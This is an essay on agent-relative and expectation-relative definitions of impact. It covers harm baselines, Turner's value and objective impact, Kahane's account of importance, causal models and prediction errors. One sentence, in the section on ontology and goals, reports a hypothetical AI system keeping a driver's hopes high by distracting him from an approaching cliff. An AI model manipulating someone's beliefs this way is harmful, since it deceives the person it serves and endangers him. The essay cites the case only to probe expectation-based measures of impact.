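# Agent-Relative and Expectation-Relative Definitions of Impact

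## What can impact be relative to?

In ordinary speech, the impact of an event is how much difference it makes. This leaves open whom it makes a difference to, and compared with what. An agent-relative definition measures impact relative to the goals and position of a particular agent, meaning a person or anything else that pursues goals. An expectation-relative definition measures how far an event departs from what someone expected. Both definitions conflict with the view that impact is a property of the event itself. The question arises for philosophers when they try to define harm or judge a risk that never materialized, and for AI researchers when they want a system to finish a task without disrupting everything around it.

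Alex Turner observes in *Deducing Impact* (2019) that a traffic jam is a very big deal to a commuter who is running late and hardly matters to anyone else. Suppose a contractor closes one lane of a motorway and a queue builds up. One commuter misses a job interview, while the driver behind her has the day free. A third driver had heard the forecast and phoned ahead to say she would be late.

The queue is the same length for all three drivers. The driver with the free day loses nothing he wanted. The driver who heard the forecast at breakfast is still worse off than on a day without roadworks, but she already expected the delay and learns nothing new from the queue. So goals and expectations can each independently change how we judge the jam's impact.

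### Who acts, who is affected, who judges

The contractor is the actor. The commuter is the affected party, the one for whom things go better or worse. A city auditor who later writes that the closure did serious damage is the judge. One person can fill all three roles, like a driver who takes the wrong exit, arrives late and blames herself for it. There can also be no actor. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Daniel Immerman gives the example of a tree branch that falls on his shoulder and injures it, which harms him even though nobody did anything.

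Immerman calls the affected party "the recipient" and treats harm as relational, because the same act can harm one person and help another. A candidate who makes a devastating point in a political debate helps himself and harms his opponent. There is no single answer to how harmful the remark was unless we specify for whom. We could add up everyone's gains and losses, but we would have to decide how much each should count, which the remark itself doesn't determine.

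We need to specify whose expectation we mean, just as we do with a goal, because it is easy to switch from one role to another without noticing. The contractor planned the closure for months and fully expected a queue, but the commuter didn't. "Everyone expected it" may be true of the people in the contractor's office but of no one on the road.

Agent-relative impact concerns how well the affected party can achieve their goals, which is different from how much their plans change. In the comments on Turner's *Attainable Utility Theory*, a follow-up to the post with the traffic jam, a commenter described a taxi driver who hears a passenger's address. The commenter thought the address had a large impact on the driver because it determines how he will drive. Turner replied that a driver who does not mind where he goes has only learned something. His plans change, but his ability to get what he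 wants stays the same. Turner allowed that one could also reasonably study how much plans change.

### Four baselines

A baseline is the situation one compares the actual situation with. Four baselines are common: the past, what would have happened otherwise, what somebody expected, and what somebody owed.

The past is the simplest baseline because it doesn't require guessing about events that never happened. But it gives the wrong answer when something else is changing at the same time. Immerman describes a doctor who treats a patient with a worsening disease and slows the decline. The patient still feels worse after the treatment than before it, so compared with the past, the treatment seems to have harmed the patient, even though the disease caused the decline.

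Comparing the patient with how he would have been without the treatment removes that problem, because he has the disease in both cases. The counterfactual comparative account uses this baseline. It says that an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. But "without it" can mean more than one thing. In another of Immerman's examples, someone bops you on the shoulder. If she had not done that, she would have pulled your hair. If she had done nothing to you at all, she would have pestered the person sitting next to you. So "if she had not bopped you" and "if she had left you alone" describe different situations, and you are better off in the second.

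Impact can also be relative to what somebody owed, which is a moral baseline. Immerman discusses a version he calls the moral minimum, in which a person meets all obligations and does nothing beyond them. If an owner neglects a dog he would otherwise have beaten, the neglect looks like a benefit to the dog compared with the beating, but it is a loss compared with the proper care he owed it. Impact can also be relative to what somebody expected. Unlike the other baselines, this one depends on information, so a forecast on the radio can change it even if nothing on the road has changed.

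The table scores the lane closure for one commuter, with invented numbers. On the day of the closure her journey takes 60 minutes.

| Baseline | Journey time in the baseline | Score of the actual journey |
|---|---|---|
| The past: yesterday's journey, in snow | 75 minutes | 15 minutes better |
| What would have happened: the same morning with the lane open | 35 minutes | 25 minutes worse |
| What she expected: a firm forecast of the jam | 60 minutes | no difference |
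| What the contractor owed: a promise to keep journeys to 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 minutes worse |

People who argue over whether this closure "really" mattered could agree on every number in the table and disagree only about which row to use. Suppose a colleague drove the same road both days but missed the forecast, so he expected the usual 35 minutes. Only his score against expectation differs, changing from no difference to 25 minutes worse, which matches the score against what would have happened. The two scores often match because people usually expect roughly what would happen anyway, and this is probably one reason everyday talk of impact rarely separates them.

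### Two meanings of "agent-relative"

In moral philosophy, "agent-relative" has a different sense and usually describes reasons for action. Thomas Nagel distinguished agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons in 1970, but called them "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit introduced the newer terms in 1984, and Nagel later adopted them.

The illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* is a phone call that would make a friend happy. Let p stand for any person and A for any act. One possible principle behind the call is:

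If A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.

On this principle it is incidental that the person on the line is a friend, and a stranger's happiness would count as much. The other possibility is:

If A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

Here the reason is agent-relative because p, the person who has it, also appears in the condition for having it. Egoism, the view that each person has reason to promote his or her own welfare, is agent-relative in this sense, while a utilitarianism that counts everybody's welfare alike is agent-neutral. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Even within ethics, as Rønnow-Rasmussen (2009) notes in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, there is no consensus on what sort of thing the distinction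 applies to. Nagel applies it to values, reasons and principles, and Parfit applies it to theories and the aims they set.

Agent-relative impact is impact whose size depends on the goals and position of an affected party, who need not be doing anything. Agent-relative impact and agent-relative reasons can each exist without the other. The commuter missed her interview because of the closure, which is a loss relative to her goals, yet a utilitarian will hold that anyone who could have prevented this agent-relative impact had an agent-neutral reason to do so. Conversely, the contractor has a reason to finish on time that nobody else has, because he promised to, and he has it even if no driver would be worse off for the delay.

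Neither sense makes impact a matter of opinion. Philosophers use the term appraiser-relativism for the view that the same moral judgment can be true when one person makes it and false when another does. The statement that the jam ruined the commuter's morning refers to her goals, but if it is true, it is also true when the auditor or the driver with the free day says it.

### Probability and expected utility

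To compare an outcome with what somebody expected, we need to express the expectation as a number. One such number is the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the forecast gives a probability of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the lane will close. The commuter's expected journey is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55 minutes. Her journey is 5 minutes worse than expected if the lane closes and 20 minutes better if it stays open. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel out, as they must when the probabilities are right.

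Minutes are a poor measure of what she cares about, though. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is relative to someone's goals. Suppose the interview starts 45 minutes after she leaves home, and arriving on time has a utility of 10 and arriving late has a utility of 0. Given the forecast, she has a 0.2 probability of arriving on time, so her expected utility is 0.2 × 10 = 2. When she sees the cones, her conditional probability of being late, given that the lane is closed, is 1, so her expected utility drops to 0. For the driver with the free day, every arrival time has a utility of 10, so his expected utility stays at 10. Expected utility therefore depends on both a person's goals, which determine the utilities, and their information, which determines the probabilities.

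Under the distinction that Nagel and Parfit drew, a theory that tells everyone to maximise actual happiness is agent-neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons, telling everyone to maximise expected happiness instead seems to make the theory agent-relative, because the expectations are presumably those of the person acting. One reply is to separate value from reasons. Happiness could be good from everyone's point of view while each person's reasons to promote it depend on what that person expects.

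### Counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been so if something had been different, such as "if the lane had stayed open, the journey would have taken 35 minutes". *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes David Lewis's account of when such statements are true, which is the best known. Lewis ranks other ways the world might have been by how closely they resemble the actual world. The statement about the lane is true if some world with an open lane and a 35-minute journey resembles ours more closely than any world with an open lane and a journey of a different length.

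Lewis's standard reading keeps the past as it was until about the moment of the change. This rules out what Lewis calls backtracking, such as arguing that the contractor would have left the lane open only if the surface had been sound, that a sound surface would have meant no potholes, and that the journey would then have taken 30 minutes.

Chance further complicates counterfactual comparisons. Imagine a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely an explosion is. Someone turns the dial up and the bomb explodes. It isn't true that leaving the dial alone would have prevented the explosion, because the bomb might have exploded on the low setting too. Lewis handles this by putting the probability inside the counterfactual, so the claim becomes that the chance of an explosion would have been much lower if nobody had touched the dial.

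A structural causal model gives a mechanical way of working out counterfactuals. It is a list of variables with equations for how each one depends on its immediate causes. The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob variable ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat variable from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The variables for the gas connection, the igniter and the meat being on the grill are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. This replacement is called an intervention. The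 meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes the effects of the flame and not its causes. This is how the model rules out backtracking.

The lane closure needs only one equation: Journey = 35 + 25 × Closed. When Closed is 0, the journey takes 35 minutes, as in the table. If one assigns probabilities to the variables whose values come from outside the model, the model yields probabilities for the others. The modeller still has to decide what to leave out. The grill equations hold only if there is enough oxygen for a flame, and the journey equation holds only if nobody crashes.

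### States, actions and values

To describe someone who can respond to events, researchers use a decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number measuring how well that step served its goals, and moves to a new state. Chance may affect what happens, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, usually written π, is a rule for picking actions.

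The value V of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows its policy:

V(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here s is the state, R₁, R₂ and so on are the coming rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value Q of an action is the same total when the agent first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy:

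Q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state in which the agent lands.

Suppose the commuter receives a reward of −1 for every minute on the road, the whole drive counts as one step, and there is also a back road that always takes 45 minutes. With the lane open, Q is −35 for the motorway and −45 for the back road, so V is −35 if she takes the better route. With the lane closed, Q for the motorway falls to −60, the back road becomes the better choice, and V is −45. The closure therefore lowers her V by 10. It lowers V by 25 for a commuter whose policy is always to take the motorway, and for a newcomer who has never heard of the back road. The driver with the free day receives no penalty for time, so his V is the same whether the lane is open or closed.

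## Does an event matter in itself or only to someone?

The lane closure made things worse for the commuter and changed nothing for the driver with the free day, though both sat in the same queue. Turner thinks impact in general is relative in this way, both to what someone values and to where they are. Turner argues this in a series of hand-drawn posts from 2019, mostly through thought experiments, some about beings whose values have almost nothing in common with ours.

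### Pebbles, torture and an asteroid

XYZ is a robot from the planet Pebblia, whose inhabitants, the Pebblehoarders, care about collections of pebbles as deeply as we care about suffering. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which the Pebblehoarders all consider worthless. For XYZ, this is roughly as bad as the destruction of the Earth would be for us. Most humans would just find it curious, and even a human living on Pebblia would mainly wonder how it would affect relations with the robots.

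Then news arrives that someone is torturing humans on Iniron, a planet far from Earth. We want to help them. XYZ doesn't, because the torture doesn't affect any pebbles. Even if XYZ were on Iniron, it would think only about how the torture affected its own concerns.

In the last case, an asteroid strikes Earth. This would matter to humans wherever they were in the universe. It wouldn't matter to XYZ if the robot were safe on Pebblia, but it would matter very much if XYZ were on Earth, because the asteroid would destroy it and it could no longer hoard pebbles.

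| Event | Human on the spot | Human far away | XYZ on the spot | XYZ far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles turn to obsidian | Minor | Minor | Disaster | Depends on whether XYZ values other robots' pebbles |
| Torture on Iniron | Disaster | Disaster | Minor, unless it affects XYZ's plans | Nothing |
| Asteroid strikes Earth | Disaster | Disaster | Disaster | Nothing |

Whether the pebbles or the torture matter to an agent on the spot depends on its goals. The asteroid matters to almost any agent there, because almost any goal requires staying alive. Turner calls impact that matters only to agents with certain goals "value impact", and impact that matters to almost any agent in that position "objective impact". Many events have both. A promotion has value impact for someone who cares about the new job, and objective impact because the extra money is useful for nearly any goal. Turner writes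 impact as the sum of the two, but the sum is informal because the posts introduce the split before any way of measuring either part.

Impact is called "objective" here because it hardly depends on the agent's goals. It still depends on the agent's position, so it is agent-relative. If someone finds 100 dollars on the pavement, almost anyone in the finder's place would be better off, but nobody on another planet benefits. Turner makes the same point with an alien who sleeps while a distant star explodes. Objective impact comes from gaining or losing things that serve many purposes, such as life or money, and these are useful only to someone who has them or can get them.

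How much something matters also depends on local circumstances. One commenter pointed out that cash would be useless on Pebblia if the robots traded only in pebbles, and Turner agreed that resources matter because of what they make possible. It depends on the agent's goals as well, since an agent that thought every outcome equally good would lose nothing in the asteroid strike. Turner sets such agents aside because they would hardly do anything and are rare among the agents one could describe.

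How many agents must an event matter to before its impact counts as objective? One answer in the discussion was that ordinary events matter either to nearly everyone in the position or to hardly anyone, so the exact line seldom makes a difference. But another commenter's example seems to fall in between. A non-transferable gift voucher for a video game shop is worth something to quite a few people and nothing to the rest. The distinction between objective and agent-relative impact is probably best treated as a matter of degree.

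### Why not measure the change in the world?

A simpler definition leaves out agents and measures an event's impact by how much it changes the state of the world, such as the positions of particles or the identities of objects. On this definition, breaking a vase has an impact because the vase becomes something else. Turner held a view like this in 2018, then argued against it in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), posted under the forum name TurnTrout.

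Some everyday counterexamples, such as losing your keys or failing a crucial exam, barely change any object but can be a very big deal. Conversely, if something jumbled up stars that we could never reach, particle positions would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. Kaj Sotala, replying to TurnTrout, gave a similar example with a pile of money on the moon. Moving the pile to Alpha Centauri changes its position by trillions of kilometres but doesn't affect what you can buy, because you couldn't reach it on the moon either.

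In the same discussion, Ricardo Meneghin questioned whether the change in the stars example is huge. He argued that real agents don't compare complete descriptions of the universe. They use simplified ones, and a useful simplification leaves out whatever makes no difference to the agent, like the air molecules it pushes aside when it moves. Jumbling the stars is a small change in such a description, while killing a person is a large one.

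This lets us still measure impact as change in the world, but only by building the agent's goals into the description of the world. XYZ's description would cover pebbles in great detail, while ours would hardly mention them. The same event on Pebblia would get a large score from XYZ and a small one from us, which is what Turner already says about impact.

Turner's other argument concerns what people think the world consists of, which philosophers call an ontology. Someone who learns that steam is made of water molecules has changed their ontology. If our sense of impact directly tracked the details of the world, it would have to do so in one of two ways:

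- It could change when our ontology changes. Then someone confused about what things consist of should also be confused about what is a big deal. But imagine getting a 20,000-dollar bonus while having no idea what anything is made of, though you can still go about your day. Turner predicts that it would feel just as significant as it does now.
- It could stay fixed whatever our ontology. Then even a drastic change in our picture of the world should leave our sense of impact alone. But people sometimes go through an ontological crisis, in which they can no longer connect what they value to the world as they now understand it. A person who has been reading physics might conclude that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner went through such a crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal, until the crisis ended and things felt normal again.

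Turner argues that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. The bonus feels the same because not knowing about particles doesn't affect what money can do for them. In a crisis, people no longer know which things in the new picture of the world are worth wanting, so they can't tell whether they are doing well or badly.

The bonus case is weaker than it looks, because a person who knows nothing about molecules still knows about money, rent and holidays, and those are the parts of the world that a 20,000-dollar bonus changes. A defender of the world-state view could say that our sense of impact tracks changes in ordinary objects and institutions, which people can recognize without knowing any physics. The crisis is better evidence because even the ordinary concepts break down in it, but Turner offers only one person's memory of it.

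Sotala's account of such crises gives Turner some support. He describes concepts as tools for meeting more basic needs, such as feeling safe or loved, which a crisis usually doesn't change. Under American law, a landowner once owned everything above the land, without limit. Once there were aeroplanes, this rule would have made every flight a trespass. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. This changed the concept of ownership but not the interests behind it. Sotala guesses that people reasoned from what they already cared about, for instance that a plane high overhead does the owner no harm.

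However, goals have their own ontology problem. John Wentworth noted, also in reply to Turner, that people care about things as they picture them, and the picture may include things that don't exist. Somebody who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy. If impact is a change in how well this person expects to do, then a convincing lie that the ghosts are happy benefits the believer. If it is a change in how well the person actually does, it's unclear what would count, since there are no ghosts. Turner accepted the point and added that an AI system could keep a driver's hopes high by distracting him from the cliff ahead.

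### What can feelings prove?

Nearly all of this evidence consists of how things feel. Turner defends the method by comparison with free will. "Do I have free will?" may be a confused question, but "Why do I think I have free will?" has an answer, because something must have caused the belief. Turner similarly suggests asking why we think some things are big deals before asking which things are.

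Explaining a belief can leave open whether it is correct. A psychologist could fully explain why people fear spiders without finding out how dangerous spiders are. Turner also tried the early posts on only about 20 people, whose intuitions mostly matched, and allows that some of the conclusions may hold only for similar minds.

Daniel Filan raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion. He suggested that anyone who wants a low-impact AI system should collect situations in which a system might do something undesirably drastic and work out what they have in common. Analysing the English word "impact" seemed to him a strange way to pursue that goal. Turner replied that he had chosen this approach mostly for exposition. He said the intuitions happened to be clear and to lead to something useful, and that another approach would have been better if they had been misleading.

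The introduction to the series, *Reframing Impact*, also makes a more modest claim than the thought experiments suggest. It asks readers to consider whether the idea makes sense as something to call impact, even if it isn't what they first had in mind. When a commenter worried that saying nothing is a big deal unless it affects your getting what you want was a tautology, Turner agreed. If it is, no thought experiment could count against it, because someone who reported a counterexample would be using the word "impact" differently.

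I think feelings can show which concept people are using when they call something a big deal, and they are evidence against the plain world-state definition of that concept. But they can't show that there is no other kind of importance. XYZ feels nothing about the torture on Iniron, but we can't tell from that alone whether the torture is unimportant or XYZ is missing something.

### Importance without anyone's goals

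Some philosophers doubt that anything can matter except to someone. *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (Hughes, 2017) reports that when people ask Simon Blackburn whether human life has significance, he answers, "To whom?" Bernard Williams similarly held that our activities could be significant or insignificant only from our own point of view.

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, replies that this confuses where value comes from with how widely we can apply it. Perhaps nothing would be valuable if nobody had ever cared about anything, but we could still ask how much value there is in a village or a galaxy, just as someone who regards mathematics as a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe. Kahane grants that some things are important only for a particular person or aim. But he says we can speak of importance in general as long as we can compare how much value different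 things have and affect, which we do all the time.

*Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (2021) gives the definition Kahane settled on, the value impact view. Despite its name, it is a rival to Turner's value impact. On Kahane's view, something's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with other things in the domain. A domain can be a career, a country or the whole universe. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself rather than as a means to something else, and overall value is the balance of good and bad. The more important something is, the more attention and concern it merits.

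Importance is therefore relative to a context, though not to anyone's goals. A slip of the tongue that offends a client may be important in a career but negligible in the history of the country. Importance also depends on how much value others contribute. Ben Jonson would have been a more important writer if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson had written the same plays and influenced the same people. If, for illustration, Shakespeare contributed 60 of the 100 units of value in Elizabethan drama and Jonson 10, removing Shakespeare's contribution would raise Jonson's share from a tenth to a quarter.

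Kahane and Turner agree about the unreachable stars. Kahane writes that it doesn't matter in itself if a lifeless gas giant explodes. Fileva (2023), in *Is It Hubris to Think We Matter?*, similarly expects that cosmic explosions will continue after all life is gone but will make no difference to anyone. On the common view that only sentient beings, or living ones, give the universe value, an event can't matter in a universe without them. However, this view doesn't require anyone to have a desire about the event for it to matter.

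This makes a difference for the torture on Iniron, which is important on Kahane's view because suffering is bad, even though XYZ is indifferent to it. Whether XYZ ought to pay attention is a separate question, as Kahane thinks he himself can justifiably ignore events of immense importance in Moldovan history. By contrast, unless pebble collections are valuable in themselves, their loss is important only through its effect on the Pebblehoarders, and only if these robots have lives that can go well or badly.

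### Does importance require causal reach?

Kahane's most striking use of the definition is what he calls the solitary significance argument:

1. Something's importance in a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things.
2. Its importance on the cosmic scale therefore depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the whole universe.
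3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe is simply the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value, whether good or bad.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

Kahane's conclusion depends on whether we are alone, which he doesn't claim to know. If there are many other intelligent species, he thinks we almost certainly lack cosmic importance. Discovering them would change what we can compare the Earth with, even though nothing on Earth would be different.

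Susan Wolf and David Benatar both deny that we could be important on a cosmic scale. As Kahane quotes them, Wolf says that without a God we can be significant only to each other, and stresses that we can't make "a big and lasting splash". Benatar argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, and concludes that life here has no significance beyond our planet. Both assume that being important on a given scale requires having a causal effect on that scale.

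Hughes goes further and argues that causal power is what people feel they lack when they look at the night sky. Things can be significant without involving value. For example, a mass of warm, moist air is significant to meteorologists if it turns a storm into a hurricane, even when the hurricane hits uninhabited land. Hughes adds that his own sense of insignificance is no weaker when he pictures a barren universe instead of one full of life, and if anything is worse. This is evidence about why some people feel insignificant, but like Turner's thought experiments, it doesn't settle whether they are insignificant.

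Kahane imagines a device that lets us change the orbits of planets in distant galaxies, where there is no life and never could be. It would give us vast causal power, but there would be no reason to move any planet one way or the other. Few people would want to use it in the hope of becoming significant. Hughes largely accepts that this kind of power isn't worth having, since he thinks power is valuable only as a means.

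Benatar's position is harder to refute because he could require an event both to have causal reach and to make a difference to value. Kahane asks why the area over which value is spread should matter. The mayor of New York is more important than the governor of Alaska, though Alaska is much larger. A part can also change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a pleasant life ends in brief, extreme agony, the agony makes the life as a whole much worse but has no effect on the earlier years. If we say that the agony caused the life to be worse, then in the same sense what happens on Earth causes the universe to be better or worse, and Benatar's objection fails.

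Benatar also objects that having the most value isn't the same as having much. The bowhead whale may live longer than any other animal in the universe, but its lifespan is still tiny compared with cosmic time. Kahane agrees about value but says importance is a matter of comparison. The whale's lifespan is short compared with the age of the universe, whereas the value on Earth, if we are alone, is all the value the universe has. This seems right given his definition. But it also means that a single slug could be supremely important in an otherwise lifeless universe, which some readers will see as a reason to want a different definition.

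### The planet whose joys and sufferings cancel out

A commenter replying to Turner described a case that separates impact on an observer from impact on the world being observed. Long ago, aliens lived on a distant planet. Some had experiences we would consider valuable, and others suffered badly. We now learn that the planet was vaporised. By our moral standards, the joy and suffering balanced so that the loss is exactly neutral. Nothing we did could have reached the aliens, so the news changes neither our expected utility nor what we should do next. The commenter said that it still feels like a big deal, and suggested that this feeling roughly tracks effects on our values and that contrived cases can trigger it by mistake.

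Turner answered that, under those assumptions, it doesn't feel impactful at all. It feels like learning a new fact, as with the taxi driver and the address. Turner added that neither of them could look into the other's mind to check that they meant the same feeling.

Whether Kahane's definition supports the commenter, by making the death of a whole planet important whoever is watching, depends on how one counts the value lost. Suppose the planet's future would have contained joys worth 1,000 and sufferings worth −1,000. The overall balance is 0 with or without the explosion, so the explosion has no importance on the definition as Kahane states it. Counting the joys and sufferings separately, and adding the sizes of the two losses, gives a change of 2,000. In a footnote to *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane considers the similar problem of what to say if Napoleon's good and bad effects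 largely cancelled out. He writes that one could point to the great difference Napoleon made to which good and bad things existed, but he isn't sure that this solves the problem.

The two views clearly differ when the sums no longer cancel. If the joys were worth 1,100, the explosion would destroy a net value of 100. For Kahane, that is a loss on the planet's scale, regardless of who hears of it. For Turner, it is bad news for a human who cares about alien happiness and had thought the planet was safe, but it does not matter to XYZ.

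The two accounts also differ on how much the explosion matters for the aliens themselves, even when the gains and losses cancel exactly. An alien whose planet explodes can no longer pursue any goal, so the explosion has as much objective impact for the aliens as the asteroid had for everyone on Earth. On Kahane's net count, it makes no difference to the planet as a whole. He can still call it important within a happy alien's life, because a single life is also a domain, but he then has to specify whose life he means.

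## Does a fully expected event have any impact?

Turner asks readers to imagine that the sun is about to explode as a supernova. The explosion would matter to almost anyone on Earth. But people who had grown up expecting it would find it a very big deal to learn that the sun would carry on as usual. We already expect the sun to carry on, so for us the same fact has no impact. Turner concludes that impact is comparative, and in this case the comparison is with what people expect.

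One commenter objected that a sudden explosion wouldn't feel impactful because life would go on as usual until it happened. Turner asked whether learning that you and your family won't die within a week really wouldn't feel like a big deal. The commenter answered that when the date of a predicted apocalypse passes, doomsday cult members wonder what to do next rather than celebrate. Cult members are an imperfect test, though, because many of them look forward to the end.

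Turner defines felt impact as a change in how well people believe they can achieve their goals. In one of Turner's examples, you are in a maze and want to reach a grey tile, but no longer can. This feels like a setback only once you understand the rules well enough to realise what has happened. A commenter added that you must also have previously expected to be able to reach the tile, and Turner agreed that the example should have included this.

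The definition does not specify how to measure the change. Another commenter suggested using a percentage of the original expectation. By that measure, a fall in expected utility from 1 to 0 (100 per cent) is larger than a fall from 100 to 1 (99 per cent), although most people would do far more to prevent the fall from 100 to 1. Subtracting one expectation from the other avoids this problem.

### What an agent could do and what it will do

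"How well people can achieve their goals" could refer to the best plan open to them or to the plan they will actually follow. Turner illustrates the difference with a sad person who has these options:

| Option | Probability of choosing it | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch Netflix | 0.90 | 1 |
| Text an ex | 0.06 | −500 |
| Work | 0.04 | 10 |

The best she could achieve is 10, but she can expect to achieve 0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10 = −28.7, because of the small risk that she texts her ex.

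Suppose her phone battery dies, and the other two options keep their relative odds. Her best option is still worth 10, but her prediction rises from −28.7 to about 1.4. If her work laptop breaks instead, the value of her best option falls from 10 to 1, but her prediction falls only slightly, from −28.7 to −30.3. Turner holds that felt impact follows the prediction, so she should feel relieved when the battery dies and barely affected when the laptop breaks.

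In decision-process terms, the best she could do resembles the value of her state under the best possible policy, and her prediction resembles its value under the policy she actually follows. Turner assumes that people can predict their own behaviour but doesn't explain how they do it. The prediction can change just because she thinks of a new option. If her plan falls through and she then notices another that isn't much worse, the impact vanishes.

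Turner was 95 per cent confident that this theory describes how people feel impacted, which leaves open whether an event can matter without changing anyone's expectations.

### Prediction errors

Turner notes that felt impact corresponds to a quantity that researchers use to train learning systems, the temporal-difference error or reward prediction error:

δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here R is the reward for the step from s to s′, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the true value V. If δ is positive, things went better than the agent estimated, and a learning system raises its estimate for s; it lowers the estimate if δ is negative.

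Suppose a worker is 90 per cent sure of a 10,000-dollar bonus. If we count utility in dollars and ignore discounting, V̂ is 9,000. If her boss confirms the bonus, V̂ rises to 10,000 and δ is +1,000. If her boss says there will be no bonus, V̂ falls to 0 and δ is −9,000.

After the confirmation, the money arrives on payday. She receives a reward of 10,000, but she no longer has a bonus to look forward to, so V̂ falls from 10,000 to 0. The prediction error is 10,000 + 0 − 10,000 = 0. On this measure, the payment has no impact because she fully expected it.

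### Why the average error is zero

The good news about the bonus is small and likely, and the bad news is large and unlikely. Weighted by their probabilities, they cancel out: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (−9,000) = 0. This happens with any news. Let x be a possible total utility and n a possible piece of news. Before the news, the agent's expectation is

E[X] = Σₓ P(x) · x

After news n, it is

E[X | n] = Σₓ P(x | n) · x

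The average of the later expectations, weighted by how likely each piece of news is, is

Σₙ P(n) · E[X | n] = Σₓ x · Σₙ P(n) · P(x | n) = Σₓ x · P(x) = E[X]

The middle step works because P(n) · P(x | n) is the probability that n and x both occur, and summing this over every possible n gives the probability of x. The average later expectation therefore equals the present one, so the expected change is zero.

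An agent with consistent probabilities always expects news to change its estimate by zero on average. For the changes to actually average zero, the agent must also be calibrated, meaning that things it considers 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time. If the firm pays the 10,000 bonus only half the time, a worker who is 90 per cent sure of it will see her expected bonus fall by 4,000 on average when she hears the news.

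This seriously limits the measure's usefulness for choosing between actions. Suppose the worker can take the job with the uncertain bonus or another job with a certain bonus of 2,000 dollars. If she knows the odds, the average change in her expectations after taking either job is zero. The measure therefore gives both jobs the same score, although one is worth 7,000 dollars more on average. Similarly, an arsonist who plans a fire well enough will expect the building to burn down, so the measure assigns the fire little or no impact relative to his expectations.

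Ignoring the plus and minus signs doesn't help much. The average size of the change is then 1,800 for the uncertain bonus, 5,000 for a bonus that depends on a coin toss, and 0 for a guaranteed one. This ranks actions by how uncertain their outcomes are, so a fully expected catastrophe still gets 0.

What is missing is a comparison between actions. The advantage function supplies one by subtracting the value of the state from the value of an action:

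A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that the advantage is also the expected prediction error given that the agent takes action a. Suppose the worker is equally likely to accept either job, so V is 5,500. The advantage is then +3,500 for the uncertain bonus and −3,500 for the certain one. If she was already sure to take the uncertain bonus, V is 9,000, and the advantages are 0 and −7,000.

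The job with the uncertain bonus is 7,000 ahead in both cases because we subtract the same V from each job's Q. The ranking therefore depends only on Q, and her expectation only determines where zero is. Designers of impact measures for AI systems often use doing nothing as the baseline instead.

### Surprise without a change in value

Prediction error also differs from surprise in general. Suppose the taxi driver thought 16 addresses were equally likely before he heard the passenger's. Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome as −log₂ of its probability, so the address gives him 4 bits of information. If every trip is worth 20 dollars to him, V̂ is 20 both before and after he hears it, so δ is 0. A medical test with even odds of good and bad news gives only 1 bit but may change V̂ greatly.

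The commenter who raised the taxi case cared about changes of plan, and in that view news can also be bad without being impactful, for instance if it leaves you with nothing to do differently. Another commenter suggested the value of information, which is how much better an agent can choose by knowing something. The address is very valuable in this sense because the driver can't earn the fare without it. Hearing it doesn't change V̂, but only because he already expected the passenger to give him some address. If the passenger refused to say where to go, V̂ would fall.

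### Expectations as a reference point

Economists have a related theory about what people experience as a gain or a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that people compare an outcome with what they recently expected, which serves as their reference point. In its simplest form, with one good and a certain expectation, the model is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

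Here c is what a person gets and r is the reference point. The function m gives consumption utility, the value of an outcome apart from any comparison. The function μ turns the difference from the reference point into a sense of gain or loss. It is steeper for losses because people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

One of their examples is an employee who confidently expects a 10 per cent raise and gets 5 per cent. Suppose she earns 50,000 dollars, m is her new salary, and μ counts a gain once and a loss twice.

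| Expected raise | Actual raise | Consumption utility | Gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 52,500 | −5,000 | 47,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 52,500 | 0 | 52,500 |
| None | 5% | 52,500 | +2,500 | 55,000 |
| None | None | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The disappointed employee ends up with a lower total than someone who got no raise and expected none, even though she earns 2,500 dollars more. An employee who expected exactly 5 per cent feels no gain, but she still has the money, which the model includes in her total. This is the main way the model differs from a measure based on prediction errors alone.

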